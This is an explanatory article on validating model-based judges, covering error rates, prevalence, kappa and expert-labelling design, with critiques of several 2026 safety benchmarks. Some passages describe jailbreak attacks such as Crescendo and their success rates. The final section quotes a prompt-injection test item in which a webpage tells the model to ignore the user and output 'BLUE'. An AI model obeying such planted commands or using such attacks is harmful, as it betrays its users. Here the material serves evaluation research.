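# Validating model-based judges, and what their verdicts can and cannot support

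## What a model-based judge is and what its verdicts are used for

A model-based judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Its input might be a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with written criteria. It returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", a score, or a preference between two answers. Most papers call the technique "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use it to test chatbots before release, researchers use it to rank models, and safety teams use it to search far more transcripts than they could read.

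Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares model-based judges with two older ways to grade, code and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it fails valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. A model can grade free-form text that no fixed rule could score. However, its verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to check them against human graders.

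The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to find out which chatbots people prefer (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). They wrote 80 two-turn questions and collected answers from six models. Then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time on the first turn, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, which is the origin of the often-repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement. With ties counted, the two numbers fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement also depended on the models, ranging from about 70% when the two were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The study measured which answers people liked, and Zheng and colleagues write that it "largely neglects safety".

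The 2023 figure is a poor guide to other judges on other data. A preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), compared five newer judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests and found a median Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.217, against a threshold of 0.6. Kappa is not directly comparable with percentage agreement, but 0.217 is low. Model-based judges have spread anyway because they are quick and cheap. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLJ Cards* that this ease removes the friction that used to make people define what they were measuring.

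### From transcript to verdict

Suppose a team runs an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines, and wants to know how often it gives unsafe advice. The assistant is the target, and each transcript is an item. The team writes a rubric, which defines "unsafe" (a dose above the licensed maximum, for instance) and gives instructions for borderline cases. A program puts the rubric and one transcript into a prompt and sends it to a language model, with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts the verdict from the text the model returns. If the verdict is a score, a threshold turns it into a label. For example, a score of 7 or more out of 10 might count as unsafe.

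"Judge" here means this whole chain, not just the language model. The prompt may ask for a grade on a single answer or a choice between two, and it may include a correct answer to grade against. Including one can matter a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20.

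Smaller changes, such as rewording the judge's prompt, can also change its verdicts. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and ran them with one judge model over the same stored responses. For one target, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this spread came from wording alone, as prompts with the same structure and framing still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt's verdicts are right.

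In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the judge's replies could not be parsed. The team has to decide whether to count such items as safe, count them as unsafe or drop them. If only 2% of the target's answers are unsafe, the effect of that decision can be larger than the unsafe rate the team wants to measure. Judges also sometimes refuse to grade, as one did for 0.76% of its requests in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

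A model-based judge may not follow the rubric it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models definitions of safety that differed from the models' built-in notion, and found that the verdicts mostly did not follow the new definitions. A team that rewrites its rubric therefore changes its judge, but not necessarily in the way it intended.

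Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) write of their own scoring tool in *When No Benchmark Exists*, "Changing any component yields a new instrument". Scores from two instruments are not directly comparable, even if both have the same name. A team therefore needs to record the model version, date of access, settings, full prompt and processing of scores, all of which Chehbouni and colleagues ask for. It also needs to check the judge again when the provider updates the model behind it, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, even if the team itself has changed nothing.

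### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To find out how good its judge is, the team needs something to check it against. A reference label is an expert's verdict on an item, here a pharmacist's. Say the pharmacists label 20 transcripts and the judge grades the same 20:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: unsafe** | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
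| **Experts: safe** | 1 (false positive) | 9 (true negatives) | 10 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

This is a confusion table, and five rates come out of it.

- Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe items that the judge passes: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly unsafe: 10 of 20, or 50%.
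- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 8 of 9, or 89%.
- The false omission rate is the share of unflagged items that are truly unsafe: 2 of 11, or 18%.

"Truly" here means "according to the experts", who can be wrong. Twenty items are also far too few for a reliable estimate, so suppose that a larger set gave the same 80% and 90%.

The team chose the transcripts so that half were unsafe, because otherwise the pharmacists would have spent most of their time reading harmless ones. Live traffic has a different mix. If 200 of 10,000 live transcripts (2%) are unsafe, the judge flags 160 of them and misses 40. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 safe ones. Precision is then 160 out of 1,140, or 14%, compared with 89% in the small table. The false omission rate falls from 18% to about 0.45%. The judge flags 11.4% of all transcripts as unsafe, nearly six times the true figure.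 These differences come only from the mix of transcripts, because the example assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption needs its own test.

### Four uses, from the least demanding to the most

Exploration is the use that needs the least accuracy from a judge. The judge searches transcripts for behaviours that nobody had thought to look for, and people then examine what it finds. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, one model converses with the target model, and a judge scores the transcript on 38 dimensions for people to follow up. A false flag wastes only a few minutes, because the person reading the transcript notices the error at once. A miss goes unnoticed, but it doesn't undermine any conclusion, because nobody has claimed that the behaviour is absent. Even a weak judge can therefore be useful. If a behaviour occurs in ten transcripts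 and the judge has a 30% chance of catching it in each, it has a 97% chance of catching it at least once, provided that its misses are independent. They often won't be, since a judge that overlooks a behaviour once may well overlook it every time.

In triage, the judge decides which items people read, and in what order. Readers of the medicines team's 1,140 flagged transcripts will find 980 false alarms and complain. The 40 unsafe transcripts that the judge didn't flag are a more serious problem, because no one reads the unflagged transcripts. A user may get hurt, and the team will find out only if the user reports it or if the team reads a random sample of unflagged transcripts. About 0.45% of these are unsafe, so a sample of 200 contains about one unsafe transcript on average.

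Comparison of targets turns verdicts into numbers: is assistant A safer than assistant B? A single wrong verdict now hardly matters. What matters is whether the errors fall more heavily on one target than on the other. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the share it flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence),

which for the medicines judge comes to 0.10 + 0.70 × prevalence. Two assistants with true rates of 2% and 4% then score 11.4% and 12.8%. Both figures are badly off, and the order is right.

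If a judge's error rates differ between the models it scores, it can rank them in the wrong order, and a buyer who sees only the two percentages could pick the worse model without noticing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case from earlier work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. A rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, which reverses the order, so at least one of the rankings is wrong.

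A correct ranking of systems is also weaker evidence of a judge's quality than it seems. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), language models graded whether documents were relevant to a search. Their agreement with human labels was only 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, because they marked far more documents as relevant than people did. They were equally lenient towards every search system, so their ranking of the systems largely matched the human one. But a rule that started with 256 human judgments and labelled every remaining document irrelevant, without assessing any of them, still reached a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

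Certification is the most demanding use of a judge's verdicts. It is a formal statement that a system meets a stated safety requirement, and customers, regulators and patients rely on it. They never see the transcripts, so they cannot catch an error, and a wrong "safe" verdict comes to light through an accident. The health care framework in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) requires stricter checks on a judge as the clinical risk rises, and in its Tiers B and C a single untested critical dimension blocks deployment. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends using judges only for screening and regression testing in high-stakes settings, "not as the final certifier". Whether a better judge could lift that restriction is a separate question that depends on more than error rates.

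### Validation for a stated use

The statement "we use a validated judge" is incomplete, because evidence about a judge supports a particular use, on a particular population of items, for a particular claim. Chehbouni and colleagues take this point from measurement theory, where validity belongs to the interpretation of a score in a context rather than to the test that produced it. They find that users often assume a judge that showed good agreement in an earlier study will also be valid for a new task. The medicines team would make the same mistake if it quoted its 89% precision as the figure for live traffic.

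Some authors limit what they claim for a judge's scores. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 of GPT-5's correctness scores and concludes that the scores could serve as comparative indicators but not as absolute ground truth. That is the right kind of conclusion, though 40 items support it only weakly. Good overall agreement with a manual check doesn't show that the judge's errors fall evenly on the systems being compared.

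A larger case comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) graded eight models with an ensemble of judges and checked candidate ensembles against 859 human-labelled responses to jailbreak attempts. The chosen ensemble passed 16.4% of the violating responses (a sensitivity of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones (a specificity of 62.1%). They had tuned it to miss few violations, accepting more false alarms in return. The team concluded that the ensemble was stable enough to compare models with one another, but that its absolute unsafe rates should not be read as precise estimates.

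The second half of that conclusion may be too mild. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but the benchmark's overall unsafe rates were only 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. The error rates from the labelled set therefore cannot hold for the benchmark responses, and using them to correct the overall rates would give a negative number of unsafe responses. The labelled set came from only 15 seed prompts and a different panel of models, and its responses were presumably harder to grade.

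The first half also needs care. Maple and colleagues themselves warn that errors may vary between models and attacks. Even if errors didn't vary, false alarms would push the ratio between two models' unsafe rates towards 1, and MLCommons bases most of its grades on the ratio of a model's unsafe rate to a reference model's. In the medicines example, with the 2% assistant as the reference, the 4% assistant is twice as unsafe, which is a "Fair" on the MLCommons scale. But the judge's figures give a ratio of 1.12, which is a "Good".

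## Collecting expert labels to check the judge against

The medicines judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% depend on the accuracy of the pharmacists' labels. If the pharmacists misunderstood the rubric, or looked at the judge's verdicts before giving their own, both figures are wrong, and readers cannot detect the error from the confusion table.

### The claim and the definition

The team first writes down the claim that the labels should support, such as "the judge catches at least 80% of the unsafe answers in live traffic". This claim determines which rate matters and where the items have to come from. The team then defines "unsafe" in enough detail that two pharmacists working separately would usually give the same label.

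The definition has to specify what counts as one item. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose and corrects it in the next turn. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, counts that conversation as unsafe because a later correction doesn't erase earlier unsafe advice. In *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform that attacks models over several turns and grades the results, the judge and the human labellers by contrast saw one response at a time, without the earlier turns. These labels can't show whether the judge misses harm that only appears when someone reads several responses together.

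The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter more than the judge's accuracy. MUSE sorts responses into five levels, from full compliance with a harmful request to no usable response. Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeds 28.5% of the time if only full compliance counts and 72.6% if partial compliance counts too. If the rubric doesn't specify the cutoff, each labeller will choose a different one.

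### Choosing experts and hiding the judge's verdict

Reference labels always describe the views of a particular group, such as the users in one region. For medical questions, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests licensed specialists. The team should name the group in advance. In practice the labellers are often whoever is available, and for MUSE they were the authors themselves.

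The choice of raters can change the result a good deal. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, checked their judges against six raters: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models. On the study's main question, the judge's kappa was 0.61 with the first author and 0.31 with the volunteers' majority vote, though the volunteers had labelled only some of the items. The first author knew the subject best, but had also helped to design the measurement and probably shared its assumptions. The judge's kappa with the two AI raters was 0.56 and 0.41. AI raters are a cheap extra check, but they may make the same mistakes as a judge that is also a language model.

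The experts then label alone, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. A pharmacist who has seen a "safe" verdict may read the transcript less closely, which would raise agreement with the judge even if the judge were no more accurate. Kutsyk and Zieliński hid both the verdicts and which of the two methods under comparison had produced each response. They finalized the written guidelines before anyone began labeling.

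DailySafe is much less clear about what its auditors saw. Deng and colleagues audited the verdicts of their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 300 randomly drawn conversations and report that the auditors and the judge agreed on safety in 269 (89.7%). They don't say whether the auditors labelled the conversations before seeing the verdicts, how many auditors there were, or how often the auditors agreed with each other. They do say that the figure comes after a manual inspection of the disagreements. With two possible labels, changing a label in one of these cases turns the disagreement into an agreement. Cases where the auditor and the judge made the same mistake aren't rechecked. The inspection can therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and 89.7% is best read as an upper estimate of what blind labelling would have given.

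That audit is also too small to show whether the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is more lenient towards its own answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the 16 models tested, and it came first on safety with 92.65%, just ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 92.48%. A random sample of 300 conversations contains only about 19 per model.

### When the experts disagree

At least two experts should label part of the set separately, so that the team can measure their agreement before they discuss the items. In MUSE, two authors labelled the same 50 items. Their kappa was 0.56 for the "hard" boundary, which separates full compliance from everything else, and 0.69 when partial compliance also counted as success. Between the judge and a human, on 140 items, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues decline to rank the human and judge figures because they come from different samples, so the judge's higher kappa at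 the hard boundary doesn't establish that it is at least as reliable as a person. With a kappa of 0.56, even the authors often disagreed about where full compliance begins, so a team can't learn much from labels like these about a judge's accuracy at that line.

Agreement among raters can also help show whether the labels or the judge are at fault. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, the author and the two AI raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.66, and each agreed less with the judge. If the labels were merely noisy, agreement would be low between every pair, so the judge probably had systematic errors.

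After measuring agreement, the team must choose one reference label per item. It can take a majority vote, bring in another expert, or let the experts discuss the item and revise their labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried discussion on a task where experts disagree a lot, judging the quality of AI safety research proposals. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, or from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Discussion can correct a misreading, but competent experts who weigh the same facts differently may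 never agree.

Baig and colleagues tested each researcher's revised preferences against those of the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. This is the right test because two people who have just discussed something will tend to agree anyway. Across all judgments, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose only for judgments the researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. With roughly 60 to 75 comparisons in each group, chance alone could account for that rise. The researchers may also have had too little time. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal.

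The medicines team should keep both sets of labels. The ones from before the discussion show how clear the rubric is, and the revised ones serve as reference labels. Whoever settles the remaining cases should not see the judge's verdicts either.

### Freezing the validation set

Disagreements usually expose gaps in the rubric, which the team will want to fix before adjusting the judge's prompt. Any item the team uses for this is no longer fit for the final test. Suppose the team tries ten versions of the prompt on the same 50 unsafe transcripts, and each version has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of them would score about 88% on average, by luck. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller, but it still makes the judge look better than it is.

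The remedy is to set some labelled items aside at the start, choose the prompt using the others, and run the chosen version once on the reserved set. Related items should stay on the same side of the split. Baig and colleagues separated the examples they showed to models from the test items by research question, because the same proposal appeared in several pairs. The medicines team could similarly keep all transcripts from one user together.

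### Which items to label

The simplest plan is to label a random sample of live traffic. This gives unbiased estimates of all five rates, but most of the labels go to harmless items. Of 500 random transcripts, about ten are unsafe, and if the judge flags eight of those, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Random sampling works better when the behaviour is common. In DailySafe, the models failed on about 43% of conversations by the judge's count, so the audit of 300 probably included nearly 130 failures. Deng and colleagues could have calculated sensitivity and specificity from the same labels, but they report only overall agreement.

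A sample balanced by true class might have 100 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts. Building it requires knowing each transcript's class beforehand, so the unsafe ones usually come from past incidents or from people who write them on purpose. We can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from this sample if its unsafe transcripts resemble those in live traffic. Past incidents may be more blatant, which makes them easier for a judge to catch.

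The team can also stratify by the judge's verdict, drawing separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged transcripts. These samples estimate precision and the false omission rate directly. Because the judge has already graded all 10,000 transcripts, the team knows the size of each group and can scale up the results to estimate sensitivity. If the pharmacists label 200 transcripts from each group and find 28 unsafe among the flagged and one among the unflagged, scaling to all 1,140 flagged and 8,860 unflagged transcripts gives about 160 and 44 unsafe transcripts. The estimated sensitivity is then 160 out of 204, or 78%.

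That estimate is close to the true 80%, but it depends on a single transcript. If the pharmacists had found no unsafe transcript among the unflagged 200, which happens about 40% of the time, the estimate would have been 100%. If they had found two, it would have been 64%. Kutsyk and Zieliński's study also relied on a few labels. For one behaviour, the judge's figures gave their new method a success rate of 3%, and the correction from human and AI raters raised it to 40%. About seven responses that the judge had rejected represented about 485, so each counted for nearly 70.

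| Items labelled | Estimated directly | Needs further information | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | All five rates, though few unsafe items | None | None |
| Balanced by true class | Sensitivity, specificity | Precision, false omission rate (both need prevalence from elsewhere) | Prevalence |
| Stratified by the judge's verdict | Precision, false omission rate | Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence (all need the size of each group) | None |
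| Flagged items only | Precision | None | The other four |

Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires labels on unflagged items as well as flagged ones. Labelling only the flagged items adds little work, because someone reads them anyway, but it doesn't show how many unsafe transcripts the judge missed. With 160 unsafe transcripts among the 1,140 flagged, the judge could have missed none (a sensitivity of 100%), 40 (80%) or 640 (20%).

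MUSE stratified its sample by verdict. Wang and colleagues selected 170 responses: 50 that the judge had labelled full compliance, 50 partial compliance, 40 in the three remaining categories, and 30 that a content filter had kept the judge from grading. Those 30 had no verdict to compare with the human labels, which left 140 for the comparison. The human labellers found that all 30 were refusals, but with a sample that small, up to about 11% of such responses could still be something else.

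Full compliance is much rarer in the attack runs than in this sample, so Wang and colleagues reweighted the groups by how often the judge gave each verdict. This produced a kappa of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.98 at the hard boundary. Precision for full compliance stays at 0.58 because it depends only on items with that verdict. They report a sensitivity of 0.94 for the unweighted sample and give no reweighted value, but the reweighted kappa and accuracy, together with the precision, imply a value of about 0.82, so 0.94 overstates the judge's sensitivity on the attack runs.

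### Checking the label behind the headline number

Some judges reach a verdict in several steps. The medicines judge might first extract the dose, then look up the licensed maximum, and finally decide whether the answer is unsafe. The pharmacists need to check the final verdict as well as each step, because if two steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

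Kutsyk and Zieliński make this argument for their own study. They train a small add-on, called SAR, that gets a language model to describe a hidden behaviour it acquired in training, and they compare it with an earlier method, Introspection Adapters. One judge decides whether a response describes the true behaviour. A second judge checks whether the remaining responses describe an invented behaviour, so a response counts as a hallucination only after two verdicts. A third judge sorts the correct descriptions into broad ones ("I give false information") and narrow ones that merely repeat the training examples.

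The paper uses the six raters' labels on samples of the final categories to correct the published figures. The judges classified 59% of the older method's responses and 29% of SAR's as hallucinations, a ratio of 2.03. With the raters' labels, the ratio is between 1.27 and 1.67, depending on which raters are used. SAR does better in every case, but the paper still claims that it "roughly halves" the rate, which is generous for a reduction of 21% to 40%.

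Other results changed more. For a model trained to give false answers, the judges had counted 420 broad descriptions among SAR's 500 responses, but the corrected count is about 110 to 150. For a model that brings up German nationalism, the older method led SAR 37 to 13 before correction and trails it about 4 to 11 after. The raters also found that 23% of the judgments on supposedly correct descriptions should have been reversed, because the response didn't describe the behaviour at all. The third judge had accepted the first judge's verdict without checking it.

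Even this check does not cover the study's main result. The corrected hallucination rates are based on rechecking only the second judge's decisions, although a human majority confirmed just 64% of the sampled responses that the first judge had accepted. The corrected rates are also for single responses, whereas the study's main measure counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses describes the behaviour. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses and its errors are independent, it would count 41% of prompts with five bad responses as successes.

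### Items on which experts reasonably differ

Some transcripts have no single right label. For example, an answer may give a safe dose but leave out a warning that some pharmacists consider essential and others don't. Guidelines usually require the expert to choose one label anyway, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. The alternative is a response set, where the expert marks every reasonable label.

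Suppose that for one transcript 30% of pharmacists would accept only "unsafe", 40% would accept only "safe", and 30% would accept either. If they must choose one label, the majority label is "safe" by 70% to 30% when the last group picks "safe", and "unsafe" by 60% to 40% when it picks "unsafe". The pharmacists' opinion of the transcript is the same in both cases. Scoring against the majority label marks a judge wrong for resolving such cases differently from the pharmacists, even if it is better than a judge that happens to resolve them the same way.

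Guerdan and colleagues write this as a formula:

observed choices = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, E describes slips of attention, and F describes how raters pick one label when they would accept several. A team that collects only forced choices can't determine F from them and has to guess it. In a test with five commercial models that judged the toxicity of online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets. The test covered one data set and one property, so the figure may well differ for medicines.

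The pharmacists should mark every label they find acceptable, or use a third label, "could be either", when both fit. The team then makes a policy decision about how many pharmacists must accept "unsafe" for an item to count as unsafe. It should make that decision before it sees the judge's results.

TASTE leaves out unclear items. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the reference answers 77% of the time, based on 85 pairs. Often no researcher in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. A stricter measure that uses only researchers who had scored both gives 83%, but it covers only 50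 pairs. The 77% also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and random removals gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

This is a sensible choice for a benchmark that needs right answers, but it changes what the result means. The 77% applies to pairs that one researcher found clear, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 reference answers. Majority votes can have a similar effect. Kutsyk and Zieliński dropped ties, which removed 18 of the 100 responses their volunteers had labelled for the first judge.

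Live traffic still contains the unclear items, and the judge gives each of them a verdict. If pharmacists can't settle 5% of the 10,000 transcripts, there are 500 unclear items, compared with 200 unsafe ones. A judge validated only on clear items could flag all 500 or none of them without changing its measured sensitivity or specificity. A better approach is to keep these items in the validation set under their own label and report both rates with them counted as safe, counted as unsafe, and left out.

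### How much a small set of labels can tell

Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 unsafe transcripts. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 transcripts would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With p for the measured share, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

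| Unsafe items caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

If the judge catches 90 of 100 unsafe answers, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 17%, which would mean 11 to 35 misses among the 200 unsafe live transcripts. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence, since 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 84%.

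Only the unsafe items count towards n here. If 2% of transcripts are unsafe, the team would have to label about 5,000 random transcripts to find 100 unsafe ones. At three minutes each, that is 250 hours of a pharmacist's time, or 500 if two pharmacists label every transcript. This workload is the main reason to use one of the other sampling plans.

Safe transcripts are easy to find, and the team should label many more than 100 of them. If the judge passes 90 of 100 safe transcripts, the same interval applies to its specificity. Over 9,800 safe live transcripts, the judge could raise anywhere from about 540 to about 1,710 false alarms.

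The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but TASTE's 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and the MLCommons labels were based on just 15 seed prompts. A judge that misinterprets one seed prompt may get dozens of responses wrong, so the interval is too narrow. Baig and colleagues allow for this in their agreement figures by resampling whole research questions instead of single pairs, and the medicines team could resample by drug or by user.

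## Measuring how well the judge agrees with the experts

The medicines team has now revised its rubric and its prompt, so it has a new judge with error rates of its own. It runs this judge once on the reserved validation set, in which the pharmacists found 100 unsafe transcripts and 300 safe ones:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: unsafe** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
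| **Experts: safe** | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| **Total** | 105 | 295 | 400 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.94) and its specificity is 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97). Many papers report a single figure for agreement instead of these two.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the experts give the same label. Here it is (90 + 285) / 400, or 93.75%. This number is easy to understand, but a judge could reach much of this agreement without any skill. A constant judge, which labels every item "safe" without reading it, would agree with the pharmacists on 75% of this set because 75% of the items are safe. Its agreement would be higher on a set with a smaller share of unsafe items.

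Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if they kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. The pharmacists call 25% of the items unsafe and the judge calls 26.25% unsafe. By chance, both would say "unsafe" on 6.6% of items (0.25 × 0.2625) and "safe" on 55.3% (0.75 × 0.7375), for a total of 61.9%. Kappa is then (0.9375 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619), or about 0.84. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that gives every item the same label gets 0. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa counts a three-point gap as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap.

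Kappa compares two raters on items that both have labelled. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, since it allows any number of raters, missing labels and several kinds of scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement comes from pairing labels at random from a pool of all the raters' labels. For the medicines judge, alpha is also 0.84. Alpha is misleading when calculated for a whole panel, because it can stay high even when one rater is bad. If five pharmacists agreed on every label in the validation set, and the team added a judge that gave every item the same label as a sixth rater, the panel's alpha would still be 0.75.

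### The same judge on live traffic

Suppose the assistant goes live and produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are unsafe. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe transcripts and 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones.

| | Validation set (25% unsafe) | Live traffic (1% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Raw agreement | 93.75% | 94.95% |
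| Raw agreement of a constant judge | 75% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Alpha | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Raw agreement has risen slightly, but a judge that labels every answer "safe" would now score four points higher than the real one while missing every unsafe answer. Kappa has fallen sharply because chance alone would now give 93.3% agreement, and the judge exceeds that by only 1.7 of a possible 6.7 points.

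Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale used in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), the medicines judge's agreement with the experts is "almost perfect" on the validation set and "fair" on live traffic, though its error rates are the same in both. Reese and colleagues chose kappa because it handles class imbalance robustly. They are partly right, because a judge that always gives the same verdict gets a kappa of zero whatever the mix of items. But the kappa of any real judge still depends on that mix.

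Kappas from two sets with different shares of unsafe items are therefore not comparable, even when the judge is the same. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on ordinary tasks with a hidden danger, such as a phishing page. They checked a GPT-4o judge against expert labels on 250 tasks for each of two systems. The judge's kappa was 0.945 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on its own and 0.864 for CoAct-1, a framework in which several models share the work. The lower kappa does not by itself show that the judge is worse at grading CoAct-1, because the two sets may have different shares of unsafe items.

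But harm was also more common in multi-agent systems. Across the whole benchmark, attacks succeeded on 73.0% of tasks with Claude alone and on 92.7% when the same model worked in a multi-agent system. A judge that misclassified 2.2% of harmful runs and 2.2% of harmless runs would have a kappa of about 0.945 at the first rate and 0.855 at the second. This comparison is rough because the benchmark counts a task as harmful if any of three runs causes harm, but the higher rate of harm alone could explain the whole drop.

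### Why sensitivity and specificity need separate figures

Judges with the same raw agreement can behave differently. Judge A in the next table is the medicines team's judge. Judge B flags items less readily than A, and judge C flags them more readily. Each judge's verdicts differ from the pharmacists' on 25 of the 400 validation items.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught, of 100 | 90 | 75 | 100 |
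| Safe items flagged, of 300 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 93.75% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| Kappa on the validation set | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe live transcripts missed, of 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Safe live transcripts flagged, of 99,000 | 4,950 | 0 | 8,250 |
| Kappa on live traffic | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Raw agreement does not distinguish these judges, and their kappas on the validation set are nearly the same. On live traffic, kappa ranks B first and C last, even though B misses the most unsafe answers and C the fewest. Kappa counts a miss and a false alarm as one disagreement each, although a miss is far more serious for the medicines team. With 99 safe transcripts for every unsafe one, false alarms dominate the result.

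Judge B's kappa of 0.86 is also much less certain than it looks. B raised no false alarms on 300 safe items, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.3%. At that rate, B would flag about 1,250 safe live transcripts and its kappa would be 0.49.

Readers who have both the sensitivity and the specificity can apply their own prevalence and decide how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. The team will also need both rates to correct the judge's counts. A judge that always returns a negative verdict is easy to spot from these rates, since its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.

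### A pilot where agreement came mostly from the label mix

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) uses real labels to compare a judge's agreement against the constant-judge baseline. Its pilot tests whether models can distinguish an instruction from text that only contains one. In one item, the user asks for a summary of a webpage, and the page contains a command to ignore the user and output the word "BLUE". Three small models run locally answered 18 items each, giving 54 responses. Reynolds labelled all of them, and one of the three models, glm-4.7-flash, then served as the judge.

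| Label | Agreement | Constant judge | Kappa | Less common labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risky responses |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% | 0.27 | 1 of 10 |
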